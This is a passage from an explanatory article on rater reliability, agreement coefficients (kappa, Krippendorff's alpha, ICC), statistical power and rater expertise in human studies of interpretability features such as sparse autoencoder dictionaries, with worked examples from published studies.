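# Rater reliability, expertise and statistical power in human studies of neural network features

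## What human studies of network features measure

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a paragraph, into an output by computing long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. Interpretability research tries to work out what these numbers represent. It usually studies features, which are single neurons, channels, directions or dictionary elements whose meaning is in question. How strongly a feature activates depends on the input. If the photographs that activate a feature most strongly all show striped fur, the feature probably has something to do with striped fur.

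Researchers who propose a new way of extracting features often claim that its features are more coherent than those of an older method. Coherence is the degree to which people see the inputs that activate a feature as sharing one recognisable thing. To support the claim, researchers ask raters questions about a sample of features from each method and compare the scores. Many of these studies are small, and a difference in scores can come from the raters or from chance as easily as from the methods.

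### Where thousands of features come from

Single neurons would be the obvious things to study, but many of them respond to mixtures. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One proposed cause is superposition: the network represents more features than it has neurons, by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that tries to undo the mixing. It rewrites the activations x of the first network as a sum,

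x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ,

where b is a constant, each d is a direction in the space of activations, and each f is the strength of one feature on the input at hand. Training rewards the autoencoder for reproducing x accurately while keeping nearly all the f at zero. The researcher chooses m, the number of features, and usually sets it well above the number of neurons. From a layer of 512 neurons Bricken and colleagues extracted dictionaries of up to 131,072 features, and they concentrated on one with 4,096.

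Feature counts are similar for other networks. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues obtained 3,840 or 7,680 features from one layer in each of six vision models in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026). The research group EleutherAI worked with 1.5 million features for GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

Concept clustering can also produce large numbers of features. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that cuts images of one class, such as police vans, into segments at three resolutions. It passes each segment through the network and groups segments with similar activations. One cluster may contain tyres and another police logos, and each cluster is treated as a feature. *ConceptExplainer* (2022), a visual tool built on this method, makes ten clusters per class by default, so an image classifier with 1,000 classes would yield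 10,000 clusters.

Neither procedure takes human understanding into account. An autoencoder can reproduce activations accurately from a handful of features that mean nothing to anyone, so researchers ask people to judge the features. Bricken and colleagues wrote that they trusted no metric more than human judgment. Three years later, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) found in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that the standard measures for vision autoencoders correlated neither with one another nor with a score that had been checked in a user study. The score measures how well an AI model predicts a feature's activity from a written description. The researchers describe the evidence on the interpretability of autoencoder features as inconclusive.

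People are too slow to look at every feature, however, so every human study of this kind draws conclusions about a whole dictionary of features from a sample. The study by Colin and colleagues is large for the field, with about 13,400 usable responses from 377 participants, and it covered between 500 and 1,300 features per model.

### Three common questions

In an intruder task, the rater sees several inputs that activate a feature and one that does not, and must pick the odd one out. The intruder is easy to spot if the activating inputs share something recognisable; otherwise the rater can only guess. The chance level, the share of correct answers expected from guessing, is one divided by the number of items. Ghorbani and colleagues showed six images at a time, so chance was 1 in 6, or about 17%. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) used five snippets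 of text, four of which activated the feature, so chance was 20%. Its human raters were right 65% of the time across 56 features. A feature score is the average of all judgments of a feature, which in this task is the share of correct answers.

In a two-alternative forced choice task, participants choose which of two inputs activates a feature more. In the version used in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023), the screen shows nine images that activate the feature strongly on one side, nine that activate it weakly on the other, and two new images in the middle. Guessing should give 50% accuracy. Colin and colleagues tested that assumption by replacing the nine strongly activating images with images from the middle of the feature's range, which carry little information about it. Participants still scored 60.0% on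 features of ResNet-50, a convolutional image classifier, and 53.6% on features of ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, probably because they could rule out whichever new image resembled the weakly activating ones. Knowing what a feature ignores is arguably a kind of knowledge about it, but the size of this effect differs between the models. The two baselines are 6.4 points apart, while the original scores, 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32, are only 3 points apart, so ViT-B/32 scores higher relative to its own baseline.

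In a third kind of study, raters look at inputs that activate a feature and judge how well a written description captures what they have in common. Sometimes the rater also writes the description. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024), raters entered an explanation if they could find one and then marked the feature as interpretable with "yes", "maybe" or "no". In other studies, an AI model writes the description. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* came with GPT-4's descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, though people still wrote better ones at the time. For *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers rated interpretations of 40 features on five-point scales without seeing the system's own scores or each other's.

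A rating has no right answer and therefore no chance level in the usual sense. Someone who ticks a five-point scale at random will average 3, but an average of 3 from careful raters means something different. Interpreting a rating requires a comparison set scored by the same procedure. Bricken and colleagues had one author score autoencoder features and ordinary neurons on the same rubric, without knowing which was which. The median was 12 for the features and 0 for the neurons, a contrast that is much easier to interpret than the 12 alone.

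### From topic models to language models

The practice goes back to topic models, programs that sort the vocabulary of a document collection into themes. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) took the five most probable words of a topic and added a sixth that was improbable there but prominent in another topic. Most people can pick out "apple" from dog, cat, horse, apple, pig and cow. Eight paid online workers tried to find the added word in each set, and the topic's score was the share who succeeded. Models that better predicted unseen documents, a standard technical measure, often had less coherent topics as judged by people.

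Topic-model researchers then largely replaced human evaluation with automatic coherence scores. In *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021) reviewed forty papers on neural topic models and found that none included a systematic human evaluation. When they ran one themselves, one of the three models was clearly best by the automatic scores but not by the human judgments.

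Meanwhile, Ghorbani and colleagues applied the intruder test to images. They gave 30 participants 15 questions about their extracted concepts and 15 about hand-labelled concepts, and the participants averaged 14.9 and 14.6 correct, respectively. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) applied two-alternative forced choice to the inner layers of an image classifier. Participants were right 82% of the time when they had synthetic example images to learn from and 92% when they had natural photographs. Paulo and Belrose, who cite Chang and colleagues as their model, applied the intruder task to language model features. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applied it to biology, with five stretches of protein, each 33 amino acids long, as the items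 and an AI model as the judge.

### How the data are layered

Human studies of network features collect judgments, where a judgment is one rater's answer to one question about one feature. A study samples features from each method or model, asks one or more questions about each feature, and collects one or more judgments per question. Zimmermann and colleagues compared nine vision models and sampled 84 features, which they call units, from each. For each model, 63 participants answered 40 questions apiece, giving 2,520 judgments, or 30 per feature. Averaging the judgments gives a score for each feature, and averaging the feature scores gives a score for the model.

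The average score in a study depends partly on chance, because a different sample of features, example images or participants would give a different average. Each participant also rates many features, so one careless person can slightly lower dozens of scores.

Studies divide their effort among these layers very differently. Paulo and Belrose answered 10 to 20 questions on a typical feature themselves. Rajamanoharan and colleagues covered 342 features with 12 rater slots and collected one judgment per feature, so a low rating could reflect either a poor feature or a strict rater. To address this, each rater saw matching features from both methods, so that strictness would largely cancel out when the methods were compared.

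### A six-point gap

Suppose a team compares two extraction methods, A and B, with a six-image intruder task. It draws 20 features from each method and collects 5 judgments per feature, or 100 per method. Raters find the intruder 82% of the time for A and 76% for B, and the team reports that A yields more coherent features.

The two methods differ by six correct judgments. A feature that all five raters judge correctly adds three more correct answers than a feature that only two judge correctly. If A's sample happened to include two features of the first kind where B's had two of the second, that would account for the entire gap. Real features vary this much. In Paulo and Belrose's data, a third of the features scored above 80% and one in seven scored below 30%.

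The standard error is the typical distance between a study's result and the true value, over many repetitions with fresh samples. For the 6-point gap between A and B, the simplest formula gives √(0.82 × 0.18/100 + 0.76 × 0.24/100) ≈ 0.057, or 5.7 percentage points, which is nearly as large as the gap itself. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to either side of the result, and intervals built this way contain the true value in about 95% of studies. Here the interval runs from −5 to +17 points, so the data are compatible with a large advantage for A or a modest one for B.

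The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large, in either direction, if the two methods were equally coherent. Here it is about 0.30, and researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is not the probability that the methods are equally coherent, and it does not measure how much they differ. The effect size measures that difference. It can be the gap itself, 6 points, or the gap divided by the standard deviation of the feature scores, which is roughly the typical distance of a score from the average. With a standard deviation of 25 points, the effect size in this second form would be 0.24.

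Statistical power is the probability that a study detects a difference of a given size if the difference exists. If A were 6 points better, a study of this design would find a statistically significant difference only about 18% of the time. The true power is probably even lower, because the formula treats all 200 judgments as independent, although the five judgments of the same feature tend to be correlated. A team that finds no significant difference with so little power has learned very little. Hoyle and colleagues planned their study to have at least 90% power.

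Published results can look much like the invented one. Rajamanoharan and colleagues scored "no", "maybe" and "yes" as 0, 1 and 2. Their new autoencoder came out ahead by 0.13, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26 and a p-value of 0.060, in a test that counted only differences in the new method's favour. They concluded that the new features were at least comparable to the old ones but could not definitively be called better, which is about as strong a conclusion as the data support.

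This arithmetic addresses only sample size, but the six-point gap could also come from inattentive raters, their lack of expertise, or disagreement among them. A rater who clicks at random finds the intruder one time in six, so if attentive raters would score 82% on both methods, nine random clicks among B's 100 judgments would be enough to lower its score to 76%. B's features might also pick out species of lichen that a botanist would recognize but a crowdworker would not, in which case its lower score reflects the choice of raters. Finally, when three of five raters find the intruder, another five might all find it, or only one might. If scores vary that much between groups of raters, the ranking of the features, and perhaps of the methods, is mostly noise.

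## Agreement between raters and the reliability of a feature's score

Researchers who use human judgments usually report a measure of either inter-rater agreement or reliability. Inter-rater agreement is how often raters give the same answer to the same question. Reliability is the share of the variation in feature scores that comes from real differences between features rather than noise. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, warn that medical researchers sometimes use the two terms interchangeably. The same confusion can easily arise in studies of network features. Because a feature's score averages many answers, it can be reliable even if raters often disagree on single questions. It is also possible for raters to agree almost always and still produce scores that barely distinguish one feature from another.

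### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percent agreement between two raters is the share of features on which they gave the same answer. It is easy to read but has no natural zero: two people who label features "coherent" or "incoherent" by tossing coins will agree on about half of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement to expect if the two raters answered independently of each other, each keeping their own rate of "yes". If one rater says "yes" to a share a of the features and the other to a share b, then pₑ = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). For more than two categories, pₑ adds up one such product per category. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the level of chance and negative for anything worse. Vanbelle and colleagues find it easier to read backwards: with a kappa of 0.69, the raters disagree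 0.31 times as often as chance would make them.

Suppose two raters judge 100 features and agree on 90. Of the other 10, each rater alone says "yes" to five.

| | Both "yes" | Both "no" | Disagree | pₑ | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most features coherent | 85 | 5 | 10 | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| Half the features coherent | 45 | 45 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

In the top row each rater says "yes" to 90 features, and two people saying "yes" at random at that rate would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The raters could therefore beat chance by at most 18 percentage points, and they beat it by 8. In the bottom row they beat it by 40 points out of a possible 50. Statisticians call this the prevalence problem, because kappa depends on how common each answer is as well as on how often the raters agree. It matters for interpretability because a good extraction method should produce mostly coherent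 features, so the same raters will tend to have a lower kappa when they rate its features.

*BanTMedQA* (2026), a set of medical questions and answers in Bengali, is an extreme case. Two raters each approved 95.0% of the pairs they checked and agreed on 90.4%, yet kappa was −0.011. The paper attributes this to the skew toward approval and also reports two coefficients that are less sensitive to it. PABAK, which assumes that chance agreement is always 50% and therefore equals 2pₒ − 1, was 0.808. Gwet's AC₁, which assumes less chance agreement the more lopsided the ratings are, was 0.894.

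Those higher figures are not very reassuring. If each rater rejected 5% of the pairs and they disagreed on 9.6%, they both rejected only about 0.2%. When one rater rejected a pair, the other nearly always approved it, so they had no common view of which pairs were bad. Kappa correctly reflects this. PABAK depends only on overall agreement, so it is 0.80 in both rows of the table above, although the rows describe different situations. Vanbelle and colleagues recommend looking at agreement on each answer separately. The agreement on "no" is the number of joint "no" answers divided by the average number of times a rater said "no". It is 5/10, or 50%, in the top row and 45/50, or 90%, in the bottom row. Anyone using the raters to weed out incoherent features needs that 50% figure, which neither the 90% overall agreement nor kappa gives directly.

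### More raters and finer scales

With more than two raters, percent agreement is usually the average over all pairs of raters. If four of five raters call a feature coherent, 6 of the 10 pairs agree, so the agreement on that feature is 60%. Fleiss' kappa averages this figure over all features and puts the result into the formula for kappa, with pₑ = p² + (1 − p)², where p is the share of "yes" among all answers by all raters. If five raters judge 100 features, and 60 features get five "yes" answers, 20 get four and 20 get one, the average agreement is 84%, p is 0.80, pₑ is 0.68 and Fleiss' kappa is 0.50.

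Fleiss' kappa pools all the raters' answers, so the raters may change from feature to feature as long as every feature receives the same number of judgments. Cohen's kappa requires the same two raters throughout, because it uses how often each person answers "yes". *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) lists crowdsourcing pools among the designs to which researchers wrongly apply Cohen's kappa. Of the 55 papers on evaluating AI agents in Caban's survey, 26 reported no chance-corrected coefficient.

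An average over pairs can hide one unusual rater. Vanbelle and colleagues use a constructed example in which five obstetricians classify 20 heart-rate traces as normal or abnormal. Pairs agree on 73% of the traces on average, and Fleiss' kappa is 0.44. One obstetrician calls 60% of the traces abnormal, while the others call 30% to 45% abnormal. Excluding that obstetrician raises average agreement to 88% and kappa to 0.74. These coefficients don't show whether that obstetrician is too strict or the other four are too lenient. They are also imprecise, since with 20 traces the 95% confidence interval around the kappa of 0.44 is 0.20 to 0.67.

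Krippendorff's alpha works with disagreement instead,

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ,

where Dₒ is the average disagreement between answers about the same feature and Dₑ is the average disagreement between any two answers in the data. The researcher chooses how to count a disagreement. For "yes" and "no" it counts as 1. For a numerical scale the usual choice is the squared difference, so that a 1 against a 5 weighs sixteen times as much as a 4 against a 5. Alpha also tolerates gaps, which makes it suitable for crowdsourced data in which some features have three judgments and others seven. On simple complete data it nearly coincides with Fleiss' kappa; in the top row of the table above it would be 0.447 instead of 0.444.

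For ratings or scores that are numbers, the common choice is the intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC:

ICC = σ²(between) / (σ²(between) + σ²(within)).

The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures reliability as the variance between features divided by the sum of that variance and the variance among ratings of the same feature. Several versions exist, which differ in how they treat a rater who is consistently strict. If one rater gives four features 2, 3, 4 and 5 points and another gives them 1, 2, 3 and 4, the two rank the features identically, and an ICC for consistency is 1. An ICC for absolute agreement counts the one-point offset as error and is 0.77. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, advise computing both, since a gap between them shows that some raters are systematically stricter. Such offsets occur in interpretability research. In the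 user study of *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), beginners gave higher ratings than experts on all seven measures.

| Coefficient | Raters | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | any number, averaged over pairs | categories |
| Cohen's kappa | the same two for every feature | categories; ordered scales if weighted |
| Fleiss' kappa | three or more, who may change, with equal numbers of judgments per feature | unordered categories |
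| Krippendorff's alpha | any number, with gaps | categories, ordered scales or numbers |
| Intraclass correlation | two or more | numbers |

All measures of agreement between raters need at least two ratings of the same item, so they can't be computed from Rajamanoharan and colleagues' main data, where each item was rated once.

### Where agreement misleads

Even good raters have to guess when a feature is incoherent, so their agreement can be low when the feature scores are reliable. Consider an intruder task with five snippets of text, in which half the features are perfectly coherent and half are meaningless. Two attentive raters pick the same snippet every time for a coherent feature and one time in five for a meaningless one. Their overall agreement is 60% and chance agreement is 20%, so kappa is only 0.50, although neither rater made an avoidable mistake. Coherent features still score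 100% and meaningless ones about 20%, and with ten questions per feature the reliability of the scores is 0.95.

Low agreement on a feature partly reflects the feature itself. Paulo and Belrose treat it that way when they write that a network counts as interpretable if people answer accurately and agree with one another. So a low kappa for method B and a high one for method A do not show that B's raters were worse. A researcher can check the quality of the raters by measuring their agreement on features known to be coherent.

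The opposite difficulty arises when all the features are coherent. Suppose a set of features has true scores that average 95%, with a standard deviation of 2 points, and each feature receives 20 judgments. Chance alone moves each score by about 5 points, which is more than the real differences between features, so the reliability is about 0.15. Two groups of raters would produce almost uncorrelated scores, even though both would find every feature easy to understand.

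Psychologists call this the reliability paradox, after *The reliability paradox* (Hedge, Powell and Sumner, 2017). The standard example is the Stroop task, in which people are slower to name the ink colour of a word such as "red" when it appears in blue ink. *Reliability and statistical power* explains that the effect shows up even in small samples, yet a person's score on one occasion predicts their score on another rather poorly. People differ little in how strongly they show the effect, so they are hard to rank. If the scores of network features also differed little, the resulting low reliability would make a list of the ten best features unreliable but would not prevent a comparison of two averages.

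Low reliability caused by noise makes a difference between two methods harder to detect. *Clarifying the reliability paradox* objects to the widespread belief that reliability is irrelevant when researchers only compare groups. Noise leaves the expected gap between the methods unchanged in percentage points, but it spreads out the feature scores, so the effect size in standard deviations is multiplied by the square root of the reliability. If two methods differ by 10 points and the true standard deviation is 25, the effect size is 0.40. With a reliability of 0.60 it drops to 0.31, and a study needs more features to detect it. It helps to report the spread of the scores alongside the reliability coefficient, because the coefficient alone doesn't show whether low reliability comes from noise or from features having similar true scores.

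Raters can also agree on a wrong answer. Caban writes of raters who score a misleading simulation that ["Agreement on a distorted signal is agreement on distortion".] In studies of network features, the most obvious distortion is the choice of examples. Paulo and Belrose found that human accuracy rose from 65% overall to 78% on the examples that activated a feature most strongly. A study that showed only those examples would produce higher scores, and probably better agreement, but would overstate how well people understand the feature across its whole range.

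Unlike a rating scale, an intruder task has a correct answer against which to check the raters' consensus. If several raters pick the same wrong snippet, something other than the feature is attracting them, perhaps that the snippet is the only one in French. Over many questions, a shared false cue can push accuracy far below chance, which random guessing cannot do. Paulo and Belrose saw this with the AI model Llama 3.1 70B as the rater. In one variant of the task, all five snippets activated the feature, four weakly and one strongly, and the model had to find the strong one. It was right about 13% of the time, against 20% for guessing.

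### How a score firms up with more judgments

Each answer in an intruder task is right or wrong, so the noise in a feature score follows the binomial formula. If raters find the intruder with probability p and answer n separate questions about the feature, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

For p = 0.65 and ten questions, the standard error is 15 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval extends about 30 points to either side. Quadrupling the number of questions halves the interval's width.

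Whether 15 points is a lot depends on how much the features differ. Suppose their true scores average 65% with a standard deviation of 25 points. The variance of a single right-or-wrong answer is then 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275, of which real differences between features contribute 0.25² = 0.0625. The reliability of a single answer, r, is the ratio of the two, 0.27. Averaging n answers leaves the differences between features as they are and divides the noise by n, which gives the Spearman-Brown formula for the reliability of the average:

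Rₙ = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r).

| Judgments per feature | Standard error of a 65% score (points) | Reliability of the scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 24 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 15 | 0.79 |
| 15 | 12 | 0.85 |
| 20 | 11 | 0.88 |
| 30 | 9 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.97 |

Most of the gain in reliability comes from the first few judgments. The formula also applies to ratings. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), individual human ratings of text had a reliability between 0.49 and 0.55, depending on the criterion. Averaging three raters should raise that to between 0.74 and 0.78, and the researchers found the averaged ratings acceptable.

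The type of question affects r, the reliability of a single answer, considerably. In the earlier example, where half the features are perfectly coherent and half are meaningless, r is 0.67 for a five-item intruder task. In a two-alternative forced choice, the meaningless features would score 50% instead of 20%, which narrows the gap between the two groups and adds lucky guesses, so r falls to 0.33. Reaching a reliability of 0.90 takes 5 judgments per feature with the intruder task and 18 with the forced choice.

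Noise also weakens the correlation between two sets of scores. If the true scores correlate at ρ, the observed correlation will on average be about

ρ × √(R₁ × R₂),

where R₁ and R₂ are the two reliabilities. Two sets of scores with reliabilities of 0.60 will correlate at about 0.60 even if they measure exactly the same thing. A modest correlation between people and a model judge can therefore mean that the judge is poor or merely that each person answered few questions. Dividing the observed correlation by √(R₁ × R₂) gives an estimate of ρ, although with small samples the estimate is itself unstable and can exceed 1.

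These formulas assume that the n judgments are independent. If ten people answer the same question about a feature, their average precisely measures how hard that question is. But the question may have had an unusually obvious intruder, and adding more raters won't correct for that. A feature's score is reliable only when the example inputs vary as well as the raters.

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of examples can affect a feature's score. The study examined automated scoring, in which one AI model describes a feature from a sample of activating text and another tests the description. The researchers repeated this procedure with fresh random examples for roughly 250 features in each of two language models, then computed the ICC of the scores. When the test was to predict the feature's activity word by word, the ICC was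 −0.02 in one language model and −0.05 in the other, so two scores of the same feature were no more alike than scores of different features. On an easier test, sorting texts into activating and non-activating, the ICC was 0.18 and 0.07. When the researchers kept the same examples and only reworded the descriptions, the ICC was between 0.82 and 0.93 on both tests.

Average scores stayed fairly stable across most of these changes, so averages alone would not have revealed the problem. The judges were AI models, and the examples affected the descriptions as well as the tests, so the figures do not apply directly to human intruder tasks. But people who judge features from a handful of examples face the same sampling problem, and few human studies measure it.

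Raters can agree on almost every individual answer while their overall scores for features agree less closely. In *C²R* (2026), three people predicted whether texts would activate a feature, and their answers matched GPT-5-mini's 97.3% of the time, but the human and model scores for the 30 features correlated at only 0.74. Each person made 15 predictions per feature, so a mismatch rate of 2.7% is less than one answer per feature on average. That can still change the ranking if most features have nearly the same score.

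### The intruder study by Paulo and Belrose

Paulo and Belrose's intruder study is one of the few studies of language model features to report agreement between people as well as between people and models. The features came from sparse autoencoders for four layers of SmolLM2, a language model with 135 million parameters. Each snippet was 32 tokens long, where a token is a word or part of a word. Four snippets activated the feature to a similar degree, and the tokens responsible were highlighted. The fifth, the intruder, activated other features but not this one, and had the same amount of highlighting on randomly chosen tokens. The highlighting makes the task fairer, though a rater might also spot the intruder because its highlighted tokens look haphazard.

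In the version published at ICLR 2026, Paulo and Belrose raised the number of features from 56 to 105, and their own accuracy as raters barely changed, from 65% to 64%. With 15 questions per feature, the middle of their usual range, a feature's score of 65% has a standard error of 12 percentage points. They sorted features into five bands of interpretability, each 20 points wide, so chance must have put many features in a neighbouring band.

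Human and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores correlated at 0.84 across the 56 features, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.74 to 0.90. If the features' true scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, which roughly fits the distribution the researchers describe, the human scores had a reliability of about 0.85, and Claude's, based on 100 questions per feature, had a reliability of about 0.97. Noise alone would then limit the correlation to 0.91, and correcting for it gives a correlation of about 0.92 between the true scores. Claude appears to rank features much as these two people did. It also tended to score them lower, which does not affect the correlation but would bias a comparison between one method judged by people and another judged by Claude.

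Paulo and Belrose measured agreement between the two people on a smaller set of 40 features, with only 3 to 5 questions each, and found a correlation of 0.87. Statisticians calculate an interval for a correlation r by transforming it to z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which has a standard error of 1/√(N − 3) for N features. For r = 0.87, z is 1.33 and the standard error is 0.16, and transforming the limits back gives an interval from 0.77 to 0.93. Claude's scores correlated at 0.86 with one person's and at 0.69 with the other's. The interval around 0.69 runs from 0.48 to 0.82, so it is uncertain how well Claude matches the second person.

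The correlation of 0.87 is surprisingly high for so few questions. With four questions, a feature can only score 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, and the table above gives such scores a reliability of 0.60. If each person had answered a separate set of four questions, the correlation between their scores should have been close to 0.60. To produce 0.87, the true scores would need a standard deviation of about 38 points. If features average 65% and never fall below chance, the standard deviation can't exceed 40, and it would reach 40 only if every feature's true score were either 100% or chance. But in the main sample, about half the features scored between 30% and 80%. Even the bottom of the confidence interval, 0.77, would require a standard deviation of 32 points.

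The most likely explanation for the high correlation is that both people answered the same questions, though Paulo and Belrose do not state whether they did. Identical questions would raise the correlation because both people would tend to spot the same easy intruders and miss the same hard ones. The correlation might also be high because the 40 features were unusually varied. If the questions were the same, 0.87 is good evidence that two experienced people respond alike to the same material, but it is little evidence of whether new snippets would yield the same feature scores. A study could measure both by giving two raters one shared set of questions per feature and a separate set each.

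The researchers also acknowledge that a person may remember earlier snippets for the same feature, whereas a model answers each question separately. They shuffled the questions so that the same feature seldom came up twice in a row. If memory still influenced a person's answers, those about the same feature would depend on one another, and the real standard errors would be somewhat larger than those given by the binomial formula.

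### Two researchers and forty interpretations

*From Input to Output* compares two annotators on ratings instead of right-or-wrong answers. The annotators read AI-written accounts of 40 features from the language model Gemma 2 2B. Each account described how the inputs that activate a feature relate to its effects on the model's output. For instance, a feature might respond to cats and make the model more likely to write "cute". The annotators rated how plausible each account was and labelled the relation as "equivalent" (the same concept on both sides), "shift" (different but connected concepts) or "break" (no coherent connection).

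| Judgment | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility, 1 to 5 | 92.5% within one point | 0.841 (weighted) |
| Plausibility of at least 4, yes or no | 92.5% | 0.826 |
| Relation: equivalent, shift or break | 70.0% | 0.576 |

The weighted kappa in *From Input to Output* penalises each disagreement by the square of its size, so a 4 against a 5 lowers it only slightly. A weighted kappa of 0.84 is therefore not directly comparable with an unweighted one of 0.58. However, agreement was also high on the yes-or-no version of the plausibility rating, where every disagreement counts in full.

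These figures are partly a result of how the sample was chosen. The researchers selected features with low, middling and high scores from their own system, which guarantees a good spread. If the annotators had found nine in ten accounts plausible, the same 92.5% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.58. Such a high rate is realistic, because at least 80% of the system's accounts passed its own plausibility test in the full set of 250 features. Stratified sampling is sensible for testing whether annotators can distinguish good accounts from bad ones, but the resulting kappa does not apply to an ordinary sample.

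For the relation labels, an agreement of 70.0% and a kappa of 0.576 imply a chance agreement of about 29%. Two people who used three labels at identical rates would agree by chance at least a third of the time, so these annotators must have used the labels at different rates. They seem to have drawn the boundaries between the labels in different places, which clearer definitions might fix. One of the paper's main findings is that 70.7% of features with reliable descriptions on both sides have a relation other than "equivalent", based on labels assigned by an AI model. That percentage is unaffected if the annotators disagreed mainly over "shift" and "break", but if they disagreed over where "equivalent" ends, another careful reader could arrive at a noticeably different one.

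### Where "substantial" agreement comes from

Researchers commonly describe kappa in words using a scale from Landis and Koch (1977), *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*. Values up to 0.20 are "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial" and above that "almost perfect". Landis and Koch called these divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing a single example in consistent terms. In that example, a neurologist in Winnipeg and another in New Orleans sorted patient records into four grades of certainty about multiple sclerosis. They agreed on 64 of 149 records from one city (kappa 0.21) and 33 of 69 from the other (kappa 0.30).

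Other scales differ from it and from one another. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls a kappa above 0.6 generally acceptable and one above 0.8 strong. For Krippendorff's alpha, *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) follows the rule that data below 0.67 should not be used to support conclusions. The same study counts an ICC of 0.75 as "excellent", while van der Ben and colleagues use a scale that calls 0.75 "good" and reserves "excellent" for 0.90 and above. Caban considers it a category error to apply the Landis and Koch scale to AI judges, and proposes minimum alphas of 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for scoring safety or bias, and 0.80 where a score decides whether a system goes into use. Tying the threshold to the stakes is an improvement, but the two higher values are Caban's own proposals.

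No universal kappa threshold can work for feature judgments, because the same raters with the same 90% agreement can have a kappa of 0.44 ("moderate") or 0.80 ("substantial"), depending on how many features are coherent. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* points out that the level of agreement needed also depends on the purpose. Selecting individual features for further study requires a reliability of perhaps 0.90, but much noisier scores are enough to compare the averages of two methods, provided there are enough features and the raters treat both methods alike.

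Labels such as "moderate" and "substantial" also don't show how uncertain a coefficient is. *From Input to Output* describes the agreement on relation labels as "substantial", but the coefficient of 0.576 is "moderate" on the scale the word comes from. With 40 features, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.38 to 0.78, or from "fair" to "substantial".

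## Expert raters, crowdworkers and authors as raters

An agreement coefficient measures agreement only among the raters who took part, and a different group might agree on different answers. Studies of network features have used crowdworkers, neural network researchers and, very often, their own authors as raters. Whether the choice matters depends on what "expert" means, because a rater can know neural networks, the task, or the subject a feature is about.

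A rater who is new to neural networks will probably look for a shared object in a set of nine photographs, while one who has worked with image classifiers knows that a feature may respond to a texture, a colour or the direction of an edge. That experience can also mislead, because a researcher who expects features to be meaningful may find a pattern in nine unrelated pictures.

Raters get to know a task by practising it and by understanding how researchers build the questions. In Paulo and Belrose's intruder task, a rater who knows that the intruder's highlighting is random can look for random highlighting and ignore the meaning. That would raise the scores of all features, including meaningless ones.

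Subject knowledge helps a rater with a feature for lichens but not with one for striped fur. Of the three kinds of expertise, it causes the most trouble when comparing extraction methods, because one method may produce more specialised features than another. The other two kinds are more likely to raise or lower both methods' scores together.

### Experts and laypeople in the laboratory

Borowski and colleagues believed their study was the first to compare experts with laypeople as judges of an explanation method. In a two-alternative forced-choice task about single channels of Inception V1, an image classifier, participants chose between two photographs and saw after each answer which one was correct.

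Experiment I tested ten people on 45 features. All ten knew convolutional networks, so the accuracies of 92% with natural examples and 82% with synthetic ones come entirely from experts. In Experiment II, thirteen laypeople and ten experts each answered 160 questions drawn from 80 features, half with natural and half with synthetic examples. Most of the experts also knew feature visualization, the technique that generates the synthetic images. Both groups saw the same images, and neither knew the aim of the study.

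The researchers expected the groups to differ but found no significant difference (F(1,21) = 0.6, p = 0.44). F compares the variation between groups with the variation within them, and values around 1 are typical when the groups do not differ. Among the experts, accuracy also showed no clear trend with experience. With synthetic images, it fell with experience in Experiment I and rose in Experiment II, and some of the experience subgroups contained only one person.

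Borowski and colleagues concluded that future studies may not need selected experts and could use larger groups of laypeople. Their evidence concerns only knowledge of neural networks. Experts and laypeople had largely the same knowledge of the task, because the first author explained it to every participant in person and everyone received feedback. The explanation for laypeople described strongly activating images as the "favorite images" of a "computer program". Several laypeople said the feedback had helped them learn new strategies. The photographs came from ImageNet, a collection of mostly everyday objects and animals, so few questions would have required specialist subject knowledge.

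### What 23 people cannot rule out

A p-value of 0.44 does not show that experts and laypeople are equally good. To judge whether they are, one needs to know how large a difference the experiment could have missed.

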